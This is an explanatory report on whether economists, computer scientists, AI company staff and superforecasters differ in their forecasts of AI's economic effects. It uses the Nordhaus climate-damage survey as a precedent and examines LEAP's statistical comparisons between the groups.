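# How disciplinary background affects expert estimates of AI's risks and economic effects

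## Who is surveyed, what they are asked and how groups are compared

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) collect forecasts of what the technology will do, and when, from people who work in relevant fields. The questions cover economic growth, jobs, the abilities of future systems and the chance that AI causes a global disaster. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most earlier surveys recruited authors from machine learning and computer science conferences. An OECD project on AI and skills also relied at first on computer scientists, who judged whether AI could answer questions from tests written for humans.

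In newer surveys, economists, policy researchers and experienced forecasters answer the same questions. Researchers can therefore look for a disciplinary gap, which is a difference between the typical estimates of groups trained in different fields.

### The groups

Two recent surveys include most of the groups relevant to this report. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey from the Forecasting Research Institute, run by Murphy and colleagues. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts for the American economy.

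| Group | What its members share | Murphy and colleagues | Karger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | a discipline | 68 | 69 |
| Computer scientists | a discipline | 76 | none |
| AI company staff | a kind of employer | 76 | 27 |
| Policy researchers | a kind of job | 119 | 25 |
| Superforecasters | a forecasting record | 60 | 38 |
| General public | none of these | 1,400 | 401 |

Only two of the groups, economists and computer scientists, are defined by discipline. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues drew the computer scientists from the most-cited authors in AI and people who wrote top-rated conference papers. They drew the economists from the most-cited authors on AI and technology, attendees of conferences on the economics of AI, and a standing panel of prominent American economists. Professors make up 54 of the 68 economists and 41 of the 76 computer scientists.

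AI company staff are defined as people who have worked on leading models or have jobs at heavily funded AI firms. Many trained as computer scientists, but the definition doesn't require it. Policy researchers work at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND, and may have studied law, politics, economics or engineering.

Superforecasters are people from any discipline with a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Most qualified by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. AI specialists have no equivalent record on the question that interests people most, the arrival of AI that matches humans across the board. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that this makes it hard to check the specialists' calibration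 (whether events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time).

Some people fit more than one group, so researchers have to decide where to put them. Murphy and colleagues go by current affiliation. A computer scientist whom they invited because of academic papers, but who now works at an AI company, counts as industry. The industry group's publication record reflects this, with a median of 9,100 academic citations against 7,100 for the computer scientists, although citation data exist for only 59% of the industry group. If researchers who leave for AI companies expect more from AI than those who stay, a difference among computer scientists will appear under this rule as a gap between computer science and industry.

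Karger and colleagues group respondents differently. An economist with a doctorate who works at an AI company can still count as an economist. They have no separate group of computer scientists, and in most of their analyses they combine company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". When they report a gap between economists and "AI experts", they are therefore comparing a discipline with a mixture of two occupations. LEAP's comparison of economists with computer scientists is closer to a comparison between disciplines.

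### The quantities

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces, and growth forecasts are predictions of its yearly rise after inflation. US GDP grew by an average of 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025. Small differences in growth compound over time. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, its summary of the 2026 study, the Forecasting Research Institute calculates that the US economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 at 3.5% growth and $43.7 trillion at 2.5%.

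Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital in use do not explain. It rises when people find better ways to use the hours and machines they already have. In the decades after the Second World War it grew by around 2% a year in the United States, and the information technology boom of the late 1990s raised its growth by about 0.6 percentage points.

The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who work or are looking for work. In the United States it was 62.6% in 2025 and was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. Researchers ask experts to estimate it alongside unemployment because the unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. If AI led people to give up looking, participation would fall even if unemployment did not rise.

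For disasters, respondents estimate a probability, which depends heavily on the threshold used. LEAP's ninth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population. Respondents gave one estimate for a catastrophe from any source and another for one directly caused by AI. Human extinction is a much narrower event, so a consistent respondent cannot give it a higher probability than a catastrophe with the same cause and deadline. Comparing one group's extinction estimate with another's catastrophe estimate therefore means little.

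### From a belief to a number

Elicitation is how a survey gets a person to state a belief as a number. The simplest form is a point estimate, a single best guess. This doesn't show how sure the person is, so researchers often ask for percentiles too. For example, someone who forecasts growth with a 10th percentile of 1%, a 50th of 2.5% and a 90th of 5% sees a one in ten chance that growth is below 1%, even odds that it is above or below 2.5%, and a one in ten chance that it exceeds 5%. The range from 1% to 5% is their 80% credible interval, which they think has an 80% chance of containing the true figure. Karger and colleagues collected these three percentiles on selected questions. LEAP typically uses the 25th, 50th and 75th.

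For yes-or-no outcomes, respondents give the probability that the event will happen by a certain date. LEAP's panellists, for instance, put a probability on AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (a famous set of problems in mathematics) by 2040. The date matters because a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is compatible with a far smaller chance by 2030.

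A survey percentage that looks like the probability of an event may measure something else. LEAP asked its panellists to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of three descriptions of AI progress as the best match to reality. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the average answer for the fastest description as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then revised its wording after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected. A panellist who felt sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest something slower would answer 23%, while thinking it almost impossible that "rapid" would get the most votes.

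Forecasts also differ in what they assume. An unconditional forecast takes everything into account, including how fast AI may progress. A conditional forecast assumes that a stated scenario comes true, such as the rapid scenario of the 2026 study, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Having both lets researchers separate disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about what effects that progress would have.

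Suppose an economist gives the rapid scenario a 10% chance and expects growth of 4% if it happens and 2% if it does not. Her overall expectation is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2%. One computer scientist agrees with her about the economy but gives the scenario a 40% chance, and arrives at 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8%. Another agrees with her about the 10% but expects 10% growth if the scenario happens, and also arrives at 2.8%. The unconditional forecasts show the same gap of 0.6 points in both cases. In the first it comes from a belief about AI, and in the second from a belief about economics. (The sum works for averages. Most surveys collect medians, for which it holds only roughly.)

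### Combining the answers

A group's median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and its mean is the average. A few extreme answers can change the mean a lot while barely moving the median. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked respondents to assume that machines roughly matching human professionals already exist, and then to estimate the chance that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19%. When the period was thirty years, the mean was lower than the median, at 62% compared with 75%. Comparing one group's median with another's mean could therefore show a gap even if both groups gave the same answers.

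Some evidence suggests that a group's median forecast is more accurate than its mean. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, compares the two on the same questions by the squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. Superforecasters' median and mean scored nearly the same, at 0.1110 and 0.1123, while the public's median scored 0.1450 and its mean 0.1586. Those questions already had answers, so the result only modestly supports using medians for forecasts about 2050. Means are useful when people divide 100% among several scenarios, because the group's means still add up to 100% and its medians may not.

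A pooled distribution keeps more of the information. Researchers fit a curve to each person's percentiles and then average the curves, so the result includes both the disagreement between people and each person's own doubt. For example, LEAP asked experts what share of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030, and the median forecast was 18%. The middle half of the experts' best guesses ran from 9% to 30%, which reflects disagreement between them. The typical expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, which reflects individual doubt. The middle half of the pooled distribution, which includes both, ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. However, the pooled result depends partly on the shape of curve the researchers choose, especially for extreme outcomes.

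Researchers may also reweight the answers, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the people they invited. Karger and colleagues weighted economists' answers by experience and continent because younger and European economists had replied in disproportionate numbers. They left their other groups unweighted because those samples were smaller, and they caution that those results describe the people recruited, not the wider profession.

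### What would count as a gap

Imagine that five economists and five computer scientists forecast annual GDP growth for 2050, in per cent. The numbers are invented.

| | Answers | Median | Mean | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1, 2, 2, 4, 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Computer scientists | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 to 5 |

The two groups' answers largely overlap, even though the typical computer scientist expects twice as much growth as the typical economist. Four of the five computer scientists gave answers within the economists' range, and all five economists gave answers within the computer scientists' range. If each economist is paired with each computer scientist, the computer scientist has the higher estimate in 13 of the 25 pairs, the economist has the higher estimate in 8, and the other 4 are ties.

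Within-group variation is the spread of answers around their own group's mean. Between-group variation is the spread of the group means around the mean of everybody. Statisticians usually measure both as variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because with groups of equal size the two parts add up exactly:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group means

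The variance is 3.2 among economists and 6.0 among computer scientists, so the average variance within groups is 4.6. The group means, 3 and 4, are each half a point from the overall mean of 3.5, so the variance between groups is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. The difference between groups therefore accounts for about 5% of the total variance of 4.85. A person's field predicts their answer poorly here, even though the medians differ by a factor of two. The gap still matters, because a finance ministry would plan for 2% if it consulted only economists and 4% if it consulted only computer scientists.

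Pooled distributions reflect each forecaster's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between forecasters. Across all the LEAP questions that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them. The 51% includes disagreement within each profession, such as between one economist and another, so it does not measure how far the professions differ.

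A difference counts as a disciplinary gap only if the groups differ in training, not just in employer or job, and answered the same question, with the same deadline and assumptions. Their answers must also have been combined in the same way, and the difference must be larger than chance would usually produce. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about one in twenty comparisons between groups that don't differ will still appear to show a difference, so a survey with dozens of questions and several groups can produce false gaps. A real gap can also be small compared with the spread of answers within each group.

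There are three competing views of the reported gaps between disciplines. The first is that training shapes the estimates, because economists learn to reason from past growth and the slow spread of earlier technologies, while computer scientists reason from how quickly AI systems are improving. The second is that discipline explains little, which fits the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that LEAP's expert groups predict broadly similar futures while individuals within each group disagree widely. The third is that sampling and wording create the gaps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that both who chooses to take part and how a question is framed can shift the results of expert surveys.

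## The view that training shapes the estimates

People who hold this view argue that a discipline teaches habits of estimation as well as facts. Economists and natural scientists could then read the same research and give different estimates, because they have different assumptions about what normally happens and what counts as a loss. The best-known evidence comes from climate change, where the two groups have disagreed about the same quantity for more than thirty years.

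### Nordhaus's survey of climate damage

In *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), William Nordhaus reported on interviews with 19 experts about the economic cost of global warming. Nordhaus is an economist who built DICE, an early and influential model linking the climate to the world economy. According to *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021), he described his interviewees as ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers.

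The interviewees considered three scenarios: warming of 3°C by 2090, 6°C by 2175 and 6°C by 2090. For each, they estimated the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the loss of world output. The median best guess was a loss of 1.9% in the 3°C scenario, 4.7% in the slower 6°C scenario and 5.5% in the faster one. Individual best guesses for 3°C ranged from no loss to 21%.

Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, published the answers of the 18 respondents who gave figures, along with averages for three groups. The averages for 3°C, as a percentage of world output lost, were:

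| Group | Low estimate (10th percentile) | Best guess (50th) | High estimate (90th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 5.5 | 13.0 | 22.0 |
| Environmental economists | 1.2 | 6.6 | 14.3 |
| Others, mostly mainstream economists | −0.1 | 1.5 | 4.4 |

The natural scientists' low estimate is higher than the mainstream group's high estimate. In their best guesses, the natural scientists expected about nine times as much damage as the mainstream group did.

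Summaries of the survey often put the gap at 20 to 30 times. The upper figure comes from Nordhaus, who wrote that eight economists from outside environmental economics gave answers "about one-30th of the magnitude estimated by the natural scientists". Keen and colleagues read this as a ratio of expected damage, but their quotation leaves out the words just before the ratio. Nordhaus's sentence begins with the potential for a "calamitous outcome", so he may have been comparing the chances of a calamity. The published best guesses support a gap of nine times.

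Nordhaus also calculated that, under the median answer, income per person would grow by 1.485% a year over the next century instead of 1.5%. One respondent remarked that it takes "a very sharp pencil" to tell a world with climate change from a world without it. The reasoning here is to start from steady growth and estimate how much warming would change it. People now attribute the same habit to economists who forecast the effects of AI.

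Some of the gap comes from what people count as harm. Respondents estimated how much of the damage would appear in the national accounts, and their average answer for 3°C of warming was 62%. Roughgarden and Schneider found that people who expected more damage tended to place a larger share of it outside the accounts, even when they left out the two highest and two lowest damage estimates. Asked about ecosystems, one economist answered, "I don't care about ants except for drugs", while another respondent warned that the loss of genetic potential could make tropical regions poorer.

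One climate scientist refused to give any figures. "I marvel that economists are willing to make quantitative estimates", he wrote, when all they had to go on was a global average temperature. Of all the answers in the survey, his may best support the training view, since he objected to an exercise the economists had accepted. His refusal probably also lowered the natural scientists' average, because Nordhaus reported that all three had profound concerns about the economic effects.

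When Roughgarden and Schneider replaced Nordhaus's own damage estimate in DICE with the natural scientists' best guesses, the model's optimal carbon tax rose about sixfold. They also noted that some researchers oppose averaging estimates from experts who hold different paradigms and would rather report each group's estimates separately.

### How few people the gap rests on

Roughgarden and Schneider did not label the individual answers by discipline, but only one combination matches their averages for the two smaller groups. The natural scientists' 13.0% is the average of just two answers, 21% and 5%. If the person who answered 21% had declined as well, the gap would have been roughly threefold instead of ninefold.

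The environmental economists' 6.6% is the average of 16.3%, 1.9% and 1.5%. The one who answered 16.3% was the second most pessimistic respondent in the survey. Without that answer, the group's average would be 1.7%, almost the same as the mainstream group's. If one of the three climate scientists gave no figure, Keen and colleagues can't be right to deduce that those three were the only people who expected a loss above 3%.

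Membership of the three groups accounts for just under half of the variance in the 18 answers, much more than the 5% in the earlier invented example. But the two highest answers alone produce about 85% of the variance, so the share would change a great deal if Nordhaus had interviewed other people in place of the two who gave them.

Many of the respondents did not specialise in climate either. Keen and colleagues count only three climate scientists among them, including Schneider, who later helped to reanalyse the answers. They find that Larry Summers had the weakest connection to the subject, having supervised studies on development and the environment as chief economist of the World Bank. Nordhaus answered his own survey.

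Keen and colleagues think the economists were badly wrong, and offer economists' training as an explanation. In 1991 Nordhaus assumed that climate change would barely affect about 87% of American output, largely because that output comes from indoor activities such as manufacturing and finance. Economics textbooks still teach Milton Friedman's principle that a model should be judged by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions. Keen and colleagues suggest that referees who had learned this principle would have let Nordhaus's assumption pass.

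This account of how a discipline could shape an estimate is plausible, but they have not tested it. They also describe a field so small that its few members would have refereed one another's papers, which could produce the same conformity whatever they had studied. Keen is an economist himself, so the training evidently doesn't have this effect on everyone who receives it.

### Discipline or knowledge of the subject

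The mainstream economists in Nordhaus's survey mostly worked on subjects other than climate change, so their low estimates could reflect how little they knew about it rather than their training in economics.

Howard and Sylvan, in *Expert Consensus on the Economics of Climate Change* (2015), surveyed economists with expertise in the subject. They invited 1,103 people who had published on climate change in a highly ranked economics or environmental economics journal since 1994, and 365 completed the survey. These economists predicted that warming of 3°C by 2090 would reduce world output by roughly 10% on average. They put the chance of losing a quarter or more of output at over 20%, compared with an average of 4.8% in Nordhaus's 1994 survey. Their estimate was much closer to that of the natural scientists in Nordhaus's survey (13.0%) than to that of the mainstream group (1.5%).

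The surveys are two decades apart, and the research changed in between, so they are weak evidence that knowledge of the subject matters more than discipline. In a later paper, *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd* (2016), Howard and Sylvan themselves interpret the higher figures as a shift in expert opinion over time. The trend seems to have continued. PreventionWeb's *Gauging economic consensus on climate change* describes a later survey of 738 economists with climate publications, who were more alarmed than economists had been five years earlier.

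Two-thirds of the people Howard and Sylvan invited in 2015 did not complete the survey, and worried economists may have been more willing to answer. The survey also included no natural scientists, so it can't show whether the gap between the professions has closed. It does show that the typical estimate within one discipline can rise several-fold. Even if training fixes how economists estimate, their estimates can still vary a lot with new evidence and with which economists are asked.

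A fairer comparison would ask both professions the same questions and select everyone for their work on climate. Pindyck (2016), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, came close. He chose experts by their publications and asked how likely climate change was to cause large falls in GDP, and how far emissions would have to drop to prevent the worst ones. He used each person's answers to calculate a social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting a ton of carbon dioxide. Economists' answers implied about $170 a ton and climate scientists' $300 or more.

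A gap therefore remained between people who had all published on the subject, although at the lower figure it was less than twofold. The comparison with 1994 is loose, because Pindyck's measure combines beliefs about damage with beliefs about emissions. Differences between individuals were also large. When Pindyck dropped outliers and kept only people who were highly confident in their answers, the estimate for the whole sample fell from above $200 to $100 or less. These exclusions changed the result by about as much as switching between economists and climate scientists.

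On some questions expertise makes little difference. Howard and Sylvan describe a survey in which Martin Weitzman asked economists what discount rate to use for climate policy, meaning the yearly rate at which the weight given to future costs should shrink. About 2,160 economists replied, and their average answer was around 4%. A subgroup of 50 eminent economists gave the same average. The answer depends partly on how much people care about later generations, and eminent economists aren't specially qualified to decide that.

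### The same argument applied to AI

In the climate surveys, economists expected less disruption than the people who study the climate. The similar claim that economists expect less disruption from AI than the people who study AI is older than the current wave of chatbots. The World Economic Forum's *Why economists and scientists disagree on long-term growth* (2018) said that most economic forecasters had "largely shrugged off" advances such as DeepMind's self-taught chess program.

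Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, gave one of the fullest explanations in a talk at Stanford University in October 2025. *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, a student-run report of the talk published by Alma Mater, sets out his argument. He began with a survey of leading growth economists, who overwhelmingly expected the world economy to grow by about 2% a year over the coming century. Most gave a 90% interval of 1% to 4%. He contrasted them with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who put a 40% chance on a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy) by 2040, and with forecasters who expect the economy to more than double every year once AI can replace human labour.

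Besiroglu attributes the economists' caution partly to the period of history they use. Growth has been steady since the Second World War, and anyone who extends that trend will forecast annual growth of 2% or 3%. Over several thousand years, however, growth was very slow until the Industrial Revolution and then sped up. The longer record gives forecasters a precedent for growth changing by a large factor.

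He also thinks economists prefer simple models based on data they can observe. There is no data on an economy in which machines do all the cognitive work, so economists tend to treat the idea as speculation. They usually study what happens when an existing technology becomes cheaper and spreads. AI researchers spend more of their time on what the next system will be able to do.

One of his examples shows how the second way of thinking leads to a large estimate. A data-centre chip that costs about $50,000 performs roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. If software could use the chip as efficiently as the brain uses its neurons, the chip could earn back its price within about a year. Owners could then spend the income on a second chip, and productive capacity could double every year. This result depends on whether such software can be built. Someone who has watched AI systems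 improve quickly may expect engineers to build it, while an economist may object to including it in a forecast before it exists.

Economists also expect bottlenecks. If production needs many steps and AI speeds up only some of them, the slow steps limit how fast the whole process can go. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this expectation accounts for most of economists' disagreement with AI optimists.

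Besiroglu's talk gives a reason why training might matter but doesn't show that it does. His description of how the two groups reason is recognisable. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy, an economist, and Besiroglu, an AI researcher, debate from much the same starting points as the talk describes. But Besiroglu compares the typical answer of a group of economists with the answers of a few AI researchers known for bold predictions, which would make the gap look large even if the typical economist and the typical computer scientist agreed. His AI experts also differ from the economists in more than their field of study, since many of them work at AI companies or spend their careers on the arrival of very powerful AI.

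### Economists who disagree with each other

Economists' published projections are spread out, though they should be fairly close together if training in economics produced low forecasts. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to raise American GDP by less than 2% over ten years. He puts the gain in total factor productivity at about 0.07 percentage points a year. In a model by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI makes output 4% higher by 2040.

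Models of explosive growth, usually defined as growth of 30% or more a year, are at the other end. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) present the case for such growth in the terms of growth economics. Potlogea, an economist, worked with Ho on a model that produces surges in growth more easily than they had expected. Over ten years, an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year makes output 0.7% higher, whereas growth of 30% a year makes the economy almost 14 times as large.

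Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, traces the spread in published forecasts to a few assumptions that people can already test. An important one is how much work AI can take over. Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. With about 5% of tasks affected and a saving of about 15%, the gain is about 0.7% over ten years. A forecaster who used the same method but expected AI to affect half of all tasks would get a gain ten times as large.

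Models of explosive growth assume far more automation than that. One, by the researcher Tom Davidson, requires AI that can replace workers across the whole economy. As Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* points out, this includes robots that can fix a leaking toilet and look after toddlers. Such robots could be as hard to build as the software, and customers may still prefer people for many services.

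The next assumption concerns the work that AI can't do. Take a much simpler case than Jones and Tonetti's model. AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the rest takes as long as before, and each unit of output needs both kinds of work. Output per hour then rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does half the work almost instantly, output only doubles, because the other half takes as long as before. If AI does 90% of the work, output can increase at most tenfold, and if it does all of the work, only the AI's speed limits output. A forecaster who expects AI to do 90% of all work and one who expects it to do all of it will therefore make very different predictions about output, even if they agree about everything AI has done so far.

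Full automation also changes where workers come from. At present a richer economy can buy more machines but can't quickly produce more people. If AI systems could do any job, firms could turn extra income into extra workers by buying more chips. Some of those workers would do research, and everyone can use a new idea at once without using it up. Doubling all the inputs would then more than double output. In a simple form,

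growth rate = c × Y^e

where Y is the size of the economy, c is a constant and e measures how far returns increase with size. When e is zero, growth is steady. When e is 0.5, the growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes four times as large, so growth keeps speeding up until something else gets in the way. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine things that might, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and a slow pace of automation, and they do not find the objections decisive.

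None of this reasoning comes from computer science. Besiroglu relies on semi-endogenous growth theory, in which growth depends on how many people are looking for ideas. Jones did much to develop that theory and also co-authored the model with the 4% figure, in which bottlenecks delay the acceleration so much that it might not be detectable until some time after 2100. Economists can therefore get very small or very large effects from tools they all learned, depending on what they assume about AI and the work it doesn't do.

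A weaker form of the training view can survive this difficulty. A few examples of economists with unusual models reveal little about what the typical economist expects. A model of explosive growth is also closer to a conditional forecast. An economist may work out what full automation would do while thinking it unlikely, whereas Acemoglu meant his figure as a prediction for the coming decade. Supporters of the training view could therefore argue that economics teaches people which assumptions to find believable, and that this training leads most economists to doubt full automation.

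Testing whether training shapes growth estimates requires asking economists and computer scientists to forecast growth under the same AI scenario. If economists still gave lower figures, their ideas about bottlenecks and slow diffusion would be the more likely cause. Even then, the two groups might have differed before their training, which is why some researchers have studied economics students.

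## The view that discipline explains little

Supporters of this view accept that experts disagree widely about AI, but they think an expert's field does little to predict their answers. Their best evidence is LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, in which economists and computer scientists answer the same questions at the same time. The two groups' typical answers are close.

### How the panel works

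The institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Each monthly survey, or wave, has five or six forecasting questions. The first three waves covered the general pace of AI progress, AI in science, and AI's adoption and social effects. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one wave. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

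Murphy and colleagues compiled lists of about 4,000 experts to recruit from. Between 8% and 9% of the computer scientists and economists on these lists took part, compared with 11% of the policy researchers and 3% of the industry staff. The organisers also asked recruits to suggest other people, including two they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. Under the scoring rules, people do best on average by reporting what they believe. For yes-or-no questions, the organisers use the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 90% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.7 × 0.1²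 + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

A similar rule applies to percentile forecasts. At the 25th percentile, the penalty for a forecast that is too high is three times the penalty for one that is too low by the same amount, and at the 75th percentile the reverse is true. Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet, so the incentive to be accurate is probably weaker on long-run questions.

### Comparing the four expert groups

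Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 14 questions for which some answers clearly imply more AI progress than others. Several were about what AI will be able to do, such as its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Others were about how widely people will use it, including the share of working hours it assists and the share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars. The rest included questions on electricity use, private investment and AI's overall importance to society.

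Many questions covered several dates and percentiles, which gave 68 separate forecasts. Four groups form six pairs, so there were 408 comparisons. For each, the researchers used a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the answers of two groups together and checks whether one group's answers tend to rank higher.

The groups differed significantly in 32 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of getting 32 or more would be only about 1%. But someone who expects many driverless trips in 2027 will usually expect many in 2030 as well, so significant results tend to come in clusters, and 32 could easily be due to chance. Murphy and colleagues conclude that experts' fields don't appear to explain their disagreement. They say this casts doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI progress and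 company staff are optimistic.

Disagreement between individual experts is much easier to see. A quarter of experts predicted that AI-discovered drugs will make up 10% or less of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter predicted 50% or more. The most doubtful tenth of experts gave a probability of 15% or less that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while the most confident tenth gave 95% or more. Such disagreement makes up about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts.

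The experts' written explanations include both styles of reasoning that Besiroglu attributed to the two professions. One expert argued from bottlenecks, pointing out that a blockage in the Suez Canal becomes more costly as world shipping grows. Others extended recent trends in AI test scores. If economists mostly argued from bottlenecks and computer scientists mostly extended trends, their forecasts should differ more than they appear to in LEAP's comparisons.

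However, the 14 questions didn't cover GDP growth or employment. The organisers asked about the number of white-collar jobs, but left that question out of the comparisons because it was unclear whether more AI progress would mean more jobs or fewer. The comparisons therefore can't show whether the groups disagree about AI's effect on growth. The questions about adoption partly test the training view, since economists should give lower answers if they expect technologies to spread slowly.

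### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The four expert groups look alike partly by comparison with people outside them. The public predicted significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts and significantly more in 21%. Superforecasters were closer to the experts, predicting significantly less progress in 26% of the forecasts and significantly more in 4%.

Later waves allow the same comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth wave, from November and December 2025, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth, from April and May 2026. In the eighth wave, the organisers repeated a question from the first survey about AI's place on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies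 by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

| Forecast | Asked in | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 2025 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| AI-discovered share of new drug sales, 2040 | 2025 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| World capacity of very large data centres, 2030 (gigawatts) | 2025 | 92 | 86 | 83 |
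| AI's level on the Technological Richter Scale, 2040 | 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same question, same people | 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year when AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The figures are medians, except those on the Technological Richter Scale, which are means. The length of a software task is the time a human expert would need to complete it.

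The gap between experts' and superforecasters' predictions is unlikely to come from a fixed habit of mind, because it can shrink or reverse quickly. On the Technological Richter Scale, it fell by about half over nine months. Superforecasters had expected slightly less progress than experts in most of the 2025 comparisons, but by 2026 they expected AI to manage day-long software tasks two years sooner than experts did. They also gave the earliest estimate of any group for when AI will outperform them at forecasting, with a median date of 2028. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the pool of superforecasters, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog summary of that result differs greatly from its full report.

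In the 2026 wave, respondents also forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' own uncertainty was much wider than this three-year gap, as they typically gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

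The institute's summary of the 2026 wave combines the four expert groups, so it can't show whether economists raised their estimates of AI's importance as much as computer scientists did.

### Whether the groups are large enough

Statistical power is the chance that a test will find a real difference of a given size, and it depends heavily on the number of people compared. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between expert groups have less power than their comparisons using the whole panel.

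Cliff's delta is one measure of the size of a gap between two groups. Researchers pair every member of one group with every member of the other. They take the share of pairs in which the first group's member has the higher estimate and subtract the share in which the second group's member does. Delta is 0 if neither group tends to be higher, and 1 if everyone in the first group is above everyone in the second. In the earlier invented example of five computer scientists and five economists, delta is (13 − 8) / 25 = 0.2, although the computer scientists' median is twice the economists'.

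If two groups of *m* and *n* people really have the same spread of opinion, chance will still push delta away from zero. Its standard deviation is roughly

√((m + n + 1) / (3mn))

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists and 60 economists among that wave's respondents. With groups of that size, delta has a standard deviation of 0.105. A gap is statistically significant if the observed delta is about twice that, or roughly 0.2. Because samples vary, the true delta has to be about 0.3 for the test to find a significant gap four times in five.

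A delta of 0.3 is large for LEAP. Delta was 0.29 between experts' and the public's forecasts of the share of working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, where the experts' median was 18% and the public's was 10%. A single comparison between economists and computer scientists would be likely to reveal a difference only if it were about that large.

Across all 68 forecasts, the average delta between experts and the public was 0.16. A gap of that size between economists and computer scientists would be statistically significant only about one time in three. The average delta between experts and superforecasters was 0.098, and a gap of that size between the two disciplines would be significant about 15% of the time.

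The share of significant results is a poor way to compare the gaps, because significance also depends on sample size. A delta of 0.085 between experts and the public on a question about driverless trips was significant because the public sample has more than 1,000 people, while a larger delta of 0.14 between experts and superforecasters on a question about AI-discovered drugs was not significant.

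The 408 comparisons are more informative together than individually. Half of them involve economists. If economists differed from each of the other three groups as much as the public differs from experts on average, about 80 comparisons should have been significant, but only 32 were. LEAP is therefore good evidence against a gap that large between economists and the other groups on these questions. An average gap of 0.1 would be expected to produce just over 40 significant comparisons, which is too close to 32 to rule out a gap of that size when the results are clustered. A gap of 0.16 between economists and computer scientists alone would also produce about 40.

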